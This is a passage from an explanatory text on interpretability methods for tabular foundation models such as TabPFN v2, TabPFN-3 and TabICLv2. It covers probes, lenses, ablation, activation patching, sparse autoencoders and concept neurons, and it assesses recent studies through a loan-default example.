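Licensing restricts which other models researchers can examine. The strongest version of TabPFN-3 is available only through an online service or an enterprise licence, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026). *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) left out TabPFN-2.5 and 2.6 because of their licence terms and instead studied TabPFN v2, released in 2025.

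### One applicant's path through TabPFN v2

TabPFN v2 is a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. A language model represents each piece of text as a vector. Hollmann and colleagues adapted the design to tables by representing each cell as a vector, with 192 numbers in the released model. The default model puts two features in each vector, but the design is easiest to understand by starting with one.

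The network first rescales each column using the mean and standard deviation of the context rows. A learned linear map then turns the applicant's rescaled balance into 192 numbers. The network uses the same map for every column, so two columns with the same values in a different order would be hard to tell apart. To prevent this, it adds a vector generated from random numbers to each column. The outcome column gets vectors too. The applicant's outcome is unknown, so the network fills in a placeholder, such as the average label of the context rows, as *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* describes.

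The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each of which has three steps:

1. Attention across columns lets each vector take in information from the other vectors in its row. The applicant's balance can combine with her income here.
2. Attention across rows lets each vector take in information from the same column in the context rows. The applicant's outcome vector can draw on the known outcomes of past borrowers.
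3. A small neural network transforms each vector separately.

This is the developers' order, but *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) puts attention across rows first. Because the steps alternate through all 12 layers, the difference matters mainly at the beginning and end.

Attention is a weighted average with weights that the network computes from the data. Each vector *i* produces three shorter vectors through learned linear maps: a query *q*<sub>i</sub>, a key *k*<sub>i</sub> and a value *v*<sub>i</sub>. (The query vector is unrelated to the query row, and every row has one.) Vector *i* then receives

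$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose that there are only two past borrowers, and that the scaled match *q*·*k*/√*d* between the applicant and each of them is 2 and 0. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, so she receives mostly the first borrower's value.

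Each attention step does this several times in parallel, in copies called heads, each with its own learned maps. TabPFN v2 has six heads in each attention step, so different heads could match borrowers on different patterns. A final linear map, the output projection, combines their results.

Attention across rows can pass information between context rows and from context rows to an applicant's row, but not from an applicant's row to any other row. The vectors of past borrowers are therefore the same whoever applies, and applicants in the same batch don't affect one another's predictions.

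None of the three steps replaces a vector outright. The network adds the result of each step to the vector that went in and rescales the sum:

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}\big(h + \mathrm{step}(h)\big).$$

This running total is the residual stream. Because layers add to it instead of replacing it, information from an early layer can still be present much later. A network may also keep working when someone skips a layer, since skipping only leaves out that layer's addition. The rescaling after each addition makes it harder to divide the final vector into contributions from each step.

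After the last layer, the readout ignores all of the applicant's vectors except her outcome vector, which it passes through a small network that returns a score for each class. The scores become probabilities, such as a default risk of 0.38.

With 1,000 past loans, five features packed in pairs and one outcome, each row has four vectors. That makes 768,768 numbers after every layer, not counting the columns that the software adds in preprocessing. TabPFN normally averages several passes, each using a differently transformed version of the table. Balef and colleagues switched this off to study a single pass, so their analysis covers only one of the passes that a bank would average in ordinary use.

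### What a vector stands for in newer models

In the simplest version of the design, an investigator could identify the vector that began as the applicant's balance, but this is harder in newer models.

| Model | What one vector represents in the main layers | Number of main layers | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | Usually two features of one row | 12 | Small network |
| TabPFN-2.5 | Three features of one row | 24 for classes, 18 for numbers | Small network |
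| TabICLv2 | A whole row | 12 | Small network |
| TabPFN-3 | A whole row | 24 | Weighted vote of context rows |

Grouping features saves computation and can also help a model tell them apart. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) explain in *TabICLv2* that features with similar distributions can otherwise end up with nearly the same representation. They put each feature into three groups, so that group *j* contains columns *j*, *j* + 1 and *j* + 3, counting from the start again after the last column. In a table with at least seven columns, no two features share more than one group. Further layers compress each row into one vector before the main layers compare rows. TabPFN-3 and TabFM have similar designs. TabFM also has one vector per row and 24 main layers, according to *Closing the Context Gap* (2026).

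Replacing a vector in TabPFN v2 may therefore change both the balance and its neighbour in the table. In the main layers of TabPFN-3, the balance has no vector of its own, so an investigator has to look for it within the vector for the whole row.

TabPFN-3's readout for classification, on the other hand, is easier to interpret. It compares the applicant's final vector with those of the context rows and averages their known labels:

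$$p = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_n^{(h)}\, y_n .$$

Here *H* is the number of heads, *N* is the number of context rows, and *y*<sub>n</sub> is 1 if borrower *n* defaulted and 0 otherwise. In a single pass, before any later adjustment, the predicted risk is exactly the weighted share of past borrowers who defaulted. The bank could list the borrowers with the largest weights. But the weights depend on vectors that have already passed through all the other layers, so the list wouldn't explain why the network treats those borrowers as similar to the applicant.

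### Linear probes

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a chosen quantity from hidden representations while the network itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. To predict a class from the vector *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> at layer ℓ, the probe is

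$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. The investigator fits *W*<sub>ℓ</sub> and *b*<sub>ℓ</sub> on some rows and tests them on others. For a numerical quantity, the probe is an ordinary linear regression, and its score is *R*², the share of variance that it explains.

Suppose an investigator gives TabPFN a table whose label is *ab* + *c* and wants to know whether a layer contains the product *ab*. If *a*, *b* and *c* are independent and standard normal, the product is uncorrelated with each of them, so a linear probe on the raw columns has an *R*² of 0. A high *R*² at some layer would mean that the network had transformed the columns so that a linear probe could recover the product. A more flexible probe could multiply *a* and *b* itself, so its success would be weak evidence that the network had computed the product.

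A linear probe measures whether information is in a convenient form, which matters because the network's next step also starts with weighted sums. It doesn't measure how much information a layer contains, since the raw row already determines *ab*. Alain and Bengio point out that a network's layers can't add information about its input. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file as code. The printout contains at least as much information, but nobody could use it to spot the lion in time. In TabPFN, this limit on information applies to all the vectors in a layer together, because a single vector can gain information through attention.

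A probe can score well even on a network that has learned nothing, so its score needs a comparison. In Alain and Bengio's experiment on handwritten digits, a probe had an error of 8% on the raw images but only 2% after the images had passed through untrained layers with random weights. Biloš and colleagues therefore also train each probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If this control does almost as well as the probe on the trained network, the result is weak evidence of what the network learned.

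Another comparison is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

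*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if a probe's selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether it found the intended property or relied on something else.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) says it is less clear how to apply this idea to properties that don't belong to individual words. Tables of continuous values have the same difficulty, because their rows rarely repeat. The labels can still be shuffled, but a probe trained on them can only guess on new rows. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies networks trained on sequences, probes with shuffled labels had average accuracies between 0.498 and 0.502 on a task where guessing gives 0.5. Selectivity then measures little more than how far the real probe beats guessing, so a random network is the more useful control for tables.

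Probing for the label can also mislead in foundation models, because the network receives the labels of the context rows as input and a probe on those rows might simply recover them. Balef and colleagues avoided this by probing only query rows. They took half of the training rows out of the context and used them to train the probe, which left the network with fewer examples to learn from.

### Reading the prediction early

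The logit lens applies the model's own readout *R* to the vector at an earlier layer:

$$\hat y_\ell = R(h_\ell).$$

A logit is a class score before its conversion to a probability. If the applicant's predicted risk is already 0.38 at layer 8, the remaining layers have little effect on that number. If the lens gives nonsense, however, the layer may still contain the prediction in a form that the readout can't use. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned linear map at each layer:

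$$\hat y_\ell = R(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Balef and colleagues retrained a copy of the whole readout for each layer, keeping the rest of the network fixed. This took between 7 and 18 hours per model on one graphics card. They trained these readouts on artificial tables, so each readout has to work on a table that was not in its training data. A probe learns from labels in the table under study, so it can succeed partly by fitting a new classifier to that table.

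Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *When Does Depth Help?* that later layers may still be needed for some rows, even when readings from an early layer are accurate on average.

### Removing a component

Probes and lenses only observe the network. Ablation changes it, by removing or neutralising a component *c* and measuring how much the error *L* rises:

$$\Delta_c = L(f_{\text{without } c}) - L(f).$$

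The component can be a layer, a head or a direction, which is a particular weighted combination of the numbers in a vector. An investigator can skip a layer, replace a head's output with zero or its average, or make all attention weights equal. To remove a direction *u* of length 1, the investigator subtracts the part of the vector that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u .$$

Ablation resembles permutation importance, but it disturbs part of the model instead of a column of the data. A rise in error shows that the unmodified later layers depend on the component's normal output. It doesn't show what the component computes, and the rise may partly reflect vectors that the later layers never received in training.

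If error doesn't rise after a component is ablated, the result is also hard to interpret, because the component might do nothing or later layers might make up for its loss. Balef and colleagues warn that ablation studies have to allow for this second possibility, called self-repair. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. For example, if two directions carry the product *ab*, removing one may not hurt the network's performance, even though the network needs the product.

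### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a hidden value with one from another run of the same network. The investigator runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one, repeats the corrupted run with one value copied from the clean run, and sees how far the output moves back. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, measure this with a restoration score:

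$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\hat y_{\text{patched}} - \hat y_{\text{corrupted}}}{\hat y_{\text{clean}} - \hat y_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose a network has learned *ab* + *c* perfectly. For the clean row *a* = 2, *b* = 3, *c* = 1, it outputs 7. Changing *a* to 0 corrupts the row and reduces the output to 1. The investigator then copies the output of one head from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the network's output rises to 4. The restoration score is (4 − 1)/(7 − 1) = 0.5.

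This shows that the head carries information about the change in *a* that later layers respond to, but not that the head does half of the multiplication. The scores of different components needn't add up to 1, and a score can be negative if the patch moves the output further from 7.

Suppose the investigator corrupts the row by setting both *a* and *b* to 0, and the network stores them in separate places before multiplying them. Restoring either place alone leaves the product at 0 and the output at 1, so each has a score of 0. Restoring both gives 7 and a score of 1. Both places are essential, but testing them one at a time would miss them. Replacing every vector after a given layer always gives a score of 1 because the later layers receive nothing else, so a perfect score for a whole layer is uninformative.

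The results also depend on how the investigator corrupts the input. With a tabular foundation model, the investigator also chooses whether to corrupt the applicant's row, changing the case to be predicted, or the context rows, changing the evidence about how features relate to default.

These experiments take little compute compared with those on language models, because TabPFN v2 has only about 7 million parameters. Biloš and colleagues estimate that their main experiments took 30 hours of GPU time, including 18 hours for patching.

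### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far require the investigator to choose a quantity or a component in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for meaningful directions without being told what they are. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each hidden vector *h* as a longer list of numbers *z*, most of which are zero, and then to reconstruct *h* from that list:

$$z = \max(0,\, E h + e), \qquad \hat h = D z + d .$$

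Training adjusts *E*, *e*, *D* and *d* to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k| .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes the entries of *z* towards zero. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but less accurate ones. The hope is that each entry of *z* will stand for one recognisable thing, whereas a single number in *h* may respond to several unrelated things. (The literature calls these entries features, but they are not columns of a table.)

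To interpret an entry, the investigator looks at the rows where its value is large. If these are all borrowers with little money and a new job, the investigator might label the entry "precarious finances". This label is a hypothesis that needs testing on new rows. It may not apply to another table, because TabPFN has no fixed meaning for a column. Even if the label is right, the model's prediction may not depend on that entry.

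### Can be decoded, or is used?

A successful probe shows that a quantity can be decoded from a layer, but not that the model uses it there. For example, a layer might contain just three numbers, *ab*, *c* and *a*, followed by a readout that adds the first two. A probe can decode *a* perfectly, but changing the third number never changes the output, even though the network used *a* earlier to calculate *ab*.

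Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on examples that all had the same value of some property, which made the property useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's representations. Other researchers found that a model's predictions followed a property more closely when the property was easier to extract. A probe's success is therefore some evidence that the model uses a property, but it isn't enough by itself.

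A probe's success is weaker evidence when the probe is looking for an input column of a tabular model. The applicant's age, for example, enters the residual stream at the start, so a probe that finds it at a later layer may have found only a leftover copy. A probe may even find a column that the model never received, if other columns are correlated with it. Conditional SHAP values can likewise assign importance to such a column.

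To test whether the model uses a quantity, the investigator has to change that quantity inside the network. In the three-number example, raising the first number by 1 should raise the output by 1. Correctly predicting the size and direction of the output's change is much stronger evidence than just seeing a change, because damaging almost any active component will alter the output.

But an intervention alone may not show which quantity a component handles. If removing a head makes predictions of *ab* + *c* worse, the head might calculate *ab* or just pass *c* along. Showing that a model uses the product at a certain layer requires both a probe that finds it there and an intervention on the same values that has the expected effect.

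Biloš and colleagues combine the methods in another way. They remove a component, then test the layers after it with both the original probe and a new one trained on the altered vectors. If only the new probe succeeds, the information is still present, but no longer in the form that the later layers learned to use.

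## What can be read from the hidden layers of tabular foundation models?

TabPFN can predict the label of a new row when its context rows follow the rule *ab* + *c*, but its predictions don't show how it does this. It might multiply *a* by *b* and add *c*, or it might look for context rows with similar values and average their labels. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta and colleagues tried to find out by training probes on the hidden layers of TabPFN v2.

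### Reading a calculation

Researchers gave a tabular foundation model artificial tables with known rules and recorded its hidden vectors for new rows. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict a chosen quantity from these vectors. They also tried the logit lens, which applies the model's own readout to earlier layers.

| Quantity | Vectors used | Layer at which it becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
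| Coefficients α and β in *z* = α*x* + β*y* | The row's vectors, except one column's | 6 |
| Product *ab* in *z* = *ab* + *c* | The row's vectors | 6 |
| Inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and product *ab* | Outcome vector only | 5 |
| Answer *z*, by linear probe | Outcome vector only | 5 |
| Answer *z*, by logit lens | Outcome vector only | 7 to 8 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the network follows the order of operations, computing the product first and then the sum. The layers in the table don't establish that order, because the answer is readable at layer 5, while the probe on the row's vectors detects the product only at layer 6. In the outcome vector, both are readable at layer 5.

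The probe could also have found the product simply because *ab* equals *z* − *c*. If one linear probe can read *z* from the outcome vector and another can read *c*, subtracting the second from the first gives a linear probe for *ab*. This would work on any network that predicts *z* accurately and keeps a copy of *c*, including one that averages the labels of similar rows and never multiplies *a* by *b*. The rule *ab* + *cd* would be a better test. With independent standard normal features, a linear combination of the answer and the four inputs could explain at most half of the variance of *ab*, so a higher score would have to come from something else in the network.

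The answer probe has a similar weakness for a linear rule with fixed coefficients. A linear probe can compute α*x* + β*y* from copies of *x* and *y*, whether or not the network has computed it. The probe can't do this for *ab* + *c*, because a linear combination of the copied inputs explains only half of the variance. Finding the answer in early layers is therefore stronger evidence that the network has computed it for *ab* + *c* than for the linear rule.

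### The probes that failed

To look for the coefficients, Gupta and colleagues first made many tables that followed *z* = α*x* + β*y*, each with its own α and β, and ran TabPFN on each separately. They joined all of a table's hidden vectors at one layer into a single vector and trained a probe to predict α and β from it. The probe did poorly even on the tables it was trained on.

They then merged the tables into one and added a column identifying the pair of coefficients used for each row. This time, probes could recover the coefficients for new rows, even without the added column's own vector as input.

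Given the first result, Gupta and colleagues suspect that the successful probes in the second recognise which original table a row belongs to and supply the matching coefficients. Leaving out the added column's vector doesn't prevent this, because attention across columns can carry its value into the other vectors. The network might therefore not represent the coefficients at all. Testing the probe on pairs of coefficients absent from its training data would check this directly, but the paper describes no such test.

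Gupta and colleagues interpret the two results to mean that TabPFN has no universal way of encoding a coefficient. If they are right, a bank that trained a probe on one set of context rows might have to retrain it whenever those rows changed.

But the failed probe is hard to interpret too. A table of 100 rows with three vectors of 192 numbers per row gives the probe 57,600 inputs but counts as only one example. A plain linear probe with more inputs than examples can usually fit its training data perfectly, even if the data are noise. Unless there were a great many tables, poor accuracy on the training tables therefore suggests that something limited the probe, such as a strong penalty on large weights or too little training.

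Rescaling may also have contributed. TabPFN standardises the label in regression, so *z* = *x* + 2*y* and *z* = 2*x* + 4*y* give the network the same input if *x* and *y* have the same values. Separate tables would then preserve the ratio of the coefficients but not their size. In the merged table, all the pairs share one scale, so the size is preserved too.

### Larger probes

Gupta and colleagues also added hidden layers to their probes. Accuracy fell as the probes grew, both for the coefficients and for the product. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the network encodes both linearly.

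A larger probe can reproduce whatever a linear one does, so with enough data and good training it shouldn't do noticeably worse. If it does, it has probably overfitted, meaning it has learned accidental patterns in its training rows, or its training went badly. Either can happen whether the network encodes the quantity linearly, in some more complicated way, or not at all, so the larger probe's worse score doesn't show how the network encodes it. Comparing the probe's training and test scores would help detect overfitting, since an overfitted probe does well on the rows it was trained on but worse on new ones.

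If the encoding is linear, a well-trained larger probe should do about as well as a linear one. *Refit the Probe* compared the two on networks trained on sequences, using a larger probe with 256 hidden units and a standard method for limiting overfitting. At the layers of interest, the larger probe improved accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points, which is reasonable evidence that the linear probes missed little of the encoded information.

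Even when a linear probe succeeds, the network may not have learned the linear encoding. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compares trained networks with untrained ones in a simulation. When the hidden layer is wide enough, linear probes do as well on random weights as on trained ones. Gupta and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained TabPFN. The sudden rise at layer 6 is some evidence that training matters, because there is no obvious reason why random layers would make the product readable at that depth.

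### Early predictions and redundant layers

A probe can read the answer at layer 5, but the model's own readout cannot until layer 8. This gap suggests that the network contains the information before it is in a form the readout can use. Gupta and colleagues call this a degree of inefficiency on simple tasks. Balef and colleagues looked for the same gap on real tables.

They studied three versions of TabPFN, the first version of TabICL, and two sizes of LimiX, another tabular foundation model. Their main tests used 49 tables with two classes, 34 of which have at most 500 rows. They ran six experiments:

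| Experiment | Main result |
|---|---|
| Compare the vectors of different layers | Adjacent layers are similar, and in four models they form clear blocks |
| Measure the distance between classes | Rows from different classes generally move apart with depth |
| Train linear probes on each layer | A probe works better on layers after the one it was trained on than on layers before it |
| Train a separate readout for each layer | Good predictions are available early |
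| Skip, repeat or swap layers | Skipping an early layer usually does the most damage |
| Skip a layer, then read the prediction after each later one | Predictions often recover, but usually not from losing the first layer |

Balef and colleagues' separate readouts follow a method from *Early Stopping Tabular In-Context Learning* (Küken, Purucker and Hutter, 2025). To save computation, that paper trained a readout for each layer of TabPFN and stopped the network once its predictions were confident enough. Balef and colleagues used their own readouts only to measure how good the predictions from each layer can be.

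With these readouts, all six models predicted well from early layers. The original readout did much worse on those layers, then improved abruptly at a depth that varied by model. So the gap that Gupta and colleagues found isn't limited to arithmetic.

The later layers still improve the predictions. From the middle layers onwards, the original readout often ranked rows as well as the separate readouts did, but assigned many of them to the wrong class. This can happen if the riskiest borrowers have the highest scores but all the scores are too low. In regression, the ranking also stopped improving before the numerical error stopped falling. A bank that only ranks applicants might not need the last layers, but one that sets interest rates from the predicted 38% would. TabPFN-3, which Balef and colleagues didn't study, ranks borrowers well but underestimates default rates, so its last layers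 might be a good place to look for the cause.

Balef and colleagues found that skipping a middle or late layer usually made little difference to the final prediction. When they read the predictions after each later layer, performance often dropped at first and then recovered, especially in TabPFN v2. This suggests that several layers do overlapping work. TabICL and the smaller LimiX also lost little performance when early layers were skipped, probably because they process the columns more thoroughly beforehand. In regression, however, TabPFN's last layer was important. They suggest that this is because the model's readout has to choose among up to 5,000 intervals of possible values.

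To see how extensive the overlap is, they trained three small models based on TabPFN v2. One had six different layers, one had a single layer, and a looped model passed its vectors through the same layer up to six times. The single-layer model was clearly the worst, but the looped model did almost as well as the six-layer one with 20% of the parameters (750,154 instead of 3,717,514). It took slightly longer to train, 69 hours instead of 62. All three were far smaller than the leading models and predicted less accurately than TabPFN-2.5.

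This experiment shows that a model can learn to reuse one layer, but not that existing models apply the same operation at every layer. When Gong and colleagues replaced the 24 main layers of the trained TabPFN-3 with repetitions of a single one, its predictions got worse on average. Shuffling or reversing the layers also made them worse on most tables. Balef and colleagues had also found that swapping layers generally hurt performance.

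Gong and colleagues also trained a readout for each layer of TabPFN-3. Over 72 tables, average accuracy rose from 82.2% at the third layer to 85.6% at the last. Most of the accuracy is available by the third layer, but the later layers still reduce errors by almost a fifth.

By the tenth layer, 72% of predictions had settled on their final class. The largest gains from later layers came on ambiguous rows, whose nearest neighbours from a different class are relatively close. If a loan applicant resembles both defaulters and repayers, layers that look redundant on average may determine whether she gets the loan. The reasons for such predictions are also particularly likely to be disputed.

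### Neurons that respond to diagnoses

A bank or hospital might want to know whether a model represents a disease, or something else more meaningful than a product of columns. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for single neurons in TabPFN v2 that respond to medical diagnoses. A neuron here is one of the 192 numbers in the outcome vector at one of the 12 layers, for a total of 2,304. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience that one brain cell might respond only to a person's grandmother.

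They used records from a hospital emergency department to predict death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these, and admission. The concepts were diagnosis codes, from broad groups such as circulatory disease down to specific conditions. For each neuron *i* and diagnosis *j*, they calculated the mutual information *I*<sub>ij</sub>, which measures how much the neuron's value reveals about the diagnosis. They then scored the neuron by its rank among all *N* neurons:

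$$s_{ij} = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of neurons } n \text{ with } I_{nj} \ge I_{ij}}{N}\right), \qquad \text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_c s_{ic}} .$$

A neuron has a selectivity of 1 if its whole score comes from one diagnosis. The rank score *s* means little by itself because, barring ties, one neuron must rank first for each diagnosis and get the maximum score of log 2,304, or 7.74, however weak its relationship to that diagnosis is.

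Most neurons were neither strongly related to a diagnosis nor selective for one. For each task, Knauer and Rodner picked the neuron-diagnosis pair with the best combination of the two scores. The neuron picked for intensive care had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations, and the one picked for admission had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents. The best pairs in the other two tasks weren't statistically significant. Since no selectivity exceeded 0.73, Knauer and Rodner say they found no true grandmother cells.

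The names Knauer and Rodner give the neurons are also uncertain. Among patients with congenital malformations, the first neuron's value was most closely related to previous intensive care, heart rate and an underactive thyroid, so it may track poor health more generally. The significance test also assumes that neurons are independent of each other and that diagnoses are as well. They accept that neither assumption is realistic, because layers pass information on and specific diagnoses belong to broader groups.

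A later tool, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), deals with some of these problems. It replaces the rank with mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1, so a weak relationship gets a low score even if it is the strongest available. It tests significance by shuffling the diagnoses among patients many times, which preserves the relationships between diagnoses. Knauer and colleagues applied it to the same emergency data and a 24-layer TabPFN with 4,608 neurons, leaving out diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly related to a diagnosis and selective for it.

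The best pairs now involved conditions such as cancer, heart failure, obesity and depression. Congenital malformations and transport accidents did not reappear. The model, the scores and the set of diagnoses had all changed, so the new result neither refutes nor supports the earlier findings.

One of the best neurons, in the first layer, responds to disorders of body salts and acidity. The model's input already has a column for fluid and electrolyte disorders, so the neuron might mostly reflect that column. Knauer and colleagues note that the neuron responds less to dehydration, which falls under the same column. The network may separate the two conditions, or salt disorders may account for more of the patients marked in that column.

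TabPFN may represent medical concepts even though few of its neurons are selective. A network can represent a diagnosis as a combination of many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to several diagnoses. A linear probe could find such combinations, but a search through single neurons would miss them.

### What these readings add to feature scores

For *z* = *ab* + *c*, the probes add less than they seem to. SHAP interaction values already distinguish a product from a sum using only the model's outputs. Finding *ab* in the hidden layers also doesn't establish that the network multiplies *a* and *b* as a separate step, because a probe could recover *ab* by subtracting *c* from *z*.

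Internal analysis is more useful for finding information that feature scores can't provide. A feature score can't be assigned to a diagnosis that isn't a column, and it doesn't show at what depth a prediction settles or how the columns affect one another. In *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?*, Swelam and colleagues (2025) tried to read these effects between columns from TabPFN v2. They trained a second network to take the model's hidden vectors for a table and predict which columns cause which others.

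On 500 new artificial tables, the method worked better than several traditional methods for finding causes. Layers 4 to 6 gave the best results. Performance was worse when TabPFN had random weights or when the second network received the vectors from before the first layer, so the trained layers contribute something. But the second network had 3.6 million trainable parameters, half as many as TabPFN, and its design affected performance about as much as the trained layers did. Half of the rows in each test table came from experiments that deliberately changed a variable. A bank's past loans include no such experiments, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on them.

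Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, looked for the label's causes by measuring the attention from the outcome vector to each group of features in TabPFN v2, without training a second network. They used 300 artificial tables with linear rules. In classification, the probability that a direct cause received more attention than another feature was around one half in the first four layers, 0.65 in the fifth and 0.94 in the eleventh.

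These results don't show whether the attention follows causes or just useful predictors, because the label came last in the causal order in all of these tables. It had causes but no effects, so its direct causes were also the features that added information beyond the others. LOCO is meant to identify those same features. A test in which the label also affects some columns would distinguish the two explanations.

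None of these studies tests whether the readings help people predict the model's behaviour on changed rows better than feature scores do. The readings also don't show whether the model uses what a probe or a neuron score finds. Attention has the same limitation, even though it is part of the model's calculation. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* examined the first layer of TabPFN-2.5 on *ab* + *c*. Two of the layer's heads concentrated their attention on a few vectors to about the same degree. Removing one of these heads changed the output more than removing any other head in any layer, while removing the other had almost no effect.

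## Which internal computations produce the prediction?

To find out what a prediction depends on, researchers have to change something inside the network, not just observe it. Biloš and colleagues did this with three tabular foundation models and summarised each model's behaviour in a rule simple enough to work out by hand.

Biloš and colleagues tested TabPFN v2, TabICLv2 and Mitra on 49 classification tables with 150 to 2,000 rows and two to ten classes, including German Credit. They used 80% of each table as context rows and the rest as query rows. Mitra has 76 million parameters, stores each row's label in a separate vector, and has no information about column order. Biloš and colleagues number layers from 0, so layer 9 is the tenth of TabPFN v2's twelve layers.

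### A weighted vote over past borrowers

In TabPFN v2, attention across rows is most concentrated at layer 9 on all 49 tables. Biloš and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the model's output from that layer's attention weights alone. For each class, they added up the weights on the context rows with that label and averaged over the layer's six heads, which amounts to a weighted vote. TabPFN-3 has a vote of this kind built into its readout, but TabPFN v2 has more layers and a small network after layer 9, so the vote is only a hypothesis about how that model behaves.

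Suppose the context contains three past borrowers and the layer has two heads:

| Past borrower | Outcome | Weight in head 1 | Weight in head 2 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | defaulted | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| B | repaid | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | repaid | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The vote for default is 0.38 and the vote for repayment is 0.40 + 0.22 = 0.62. The vote divides the applicant's risk among past borrowers, rather than among the columns of her data as SHAP values would.

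Biloš and colleagues call a rule faithful if it meets four criteria:

1. Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
3. It picks the same classes as the model far more often than chance would (a Cohen's κ of at least 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).
4. It still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network the rule mentions.

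The vote's correlation with the model's probabilities averaged 0.89 and was 0.97 on German Credit. The vote met the first two criteria on 40 of the 49 tables. Its average accuracy was 0.804, compared with 0.854 for the model. This 5-point gap exceeds the limit, mainly because the vote does badly on some tables with many classes.

Two sets of probabilities can be highly correlated and still differ, because correlation ignores scale. The vote's confidence differed from its accuracy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the model. The vote is therefore a reasonable account of why TabPFN v2 puts an applicant in one class and not the other, but a bank couldn't use it to justify the 38% figure.

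To test whether the model needs these weights, Biloš and colleagues made all the attention weights at layer 9 equal. Accuracy on ten of the tables fell from 0.874 to 0.488, about what a model would score by always guessing the most common class. The example shows why accuracy fell, because equal weights give every applicant a vote of one third for default, whatever her row contains.

This is strong evidence that the model depends on attention at layer 9, but the test in the fourth criterion would instead keep layer 9's attention and disable attention elsewhere. Other parts of the network matter too, since disabling the small neural network inside any one layer reduced accuracy on the same ten tables to about 0.42. That result is hard to reconcile with Balef and colleagues' finding that TabPFN v2 usually performs almost as well when they skip a whole middle or late layer. Biloš and colleagues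 accept that attention at layer 9 is necessary but not sufficient. They present their rules as descriptions of the models' behavior, not of their internal computation.

The vote also doesn't explain why some borrowers get more weight than others. Distances between the raw rows explain only 22% of the variance in the weights at layer 9. Distances between the model's own vectors one layer earlier explain 48%, and a combination of four distance measures explains 60%. The model therefore computes much of the similarity between the applicant and other borrowers before the vote.

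Linear probes for the class had an average accuracy of 0.47 at layer 8 and 0.78 at layer 9, but this jump may reflect how the probes were trained and tested more than when the network works out the class. Biloš and colleagues trained them on context rows and tested them on query rows, so the probes may have learned to read a copied label that query rows lack. Some early layers scored only about 0.3, well below the 0.5 from always guessing the most common class, which fits this explanation. Balef and colleagues avoided this problem and got good predictions from much earlier layers.

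The first layer has a different role. When Biloš and colleagues disabled that layer's small neural network, the score of a probe trained on the intact model fell from 0.78 to 0.40 at layer 9. A new probe trained on the altered vectors still did better than chance, so some information about the class survived in a different form.

### The nearest class average

A different rule fits TabICLv2. The rule averages the final vectors of the context rows in each class and assigns the applicant to the class with the nearest average. If the vectors had only two numbers, the average for repaid loans might be (1, 1) and the average for defaults (4, 1). An applicant at (2, 1) is 1 away from the first and 2 from the second, so the rule predicts repayment. The rule's accuracy was 0.854, compared with 0.864 for the model, and it met the first two criteria on 43 tables.

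Attention in TabICLv2 is never sharply concentrated. Making the attention weights equal in the first or last main layer, or in any two neighbouring ones, lowered performance by at most about 4 percentage points on average, but doing so in all twelve lowered it by 29. This suggests that the layers can compensate for one another as long as some keep their original weights. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt) replaces up to about 94% of the blocks in such models with a linear map while preserving performance.

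Biloš and colleagues then applied each rule to the other models' hidden representations. The table shows the average accuracy over the 49 tables:

| Model | Model's own readout | Attention vote | Five nearest neighbours | Nearest class average | New linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.547 | 0.523 | 0.617 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.856 | 0.854 | 0.859 |
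| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.769 | 0.776 |

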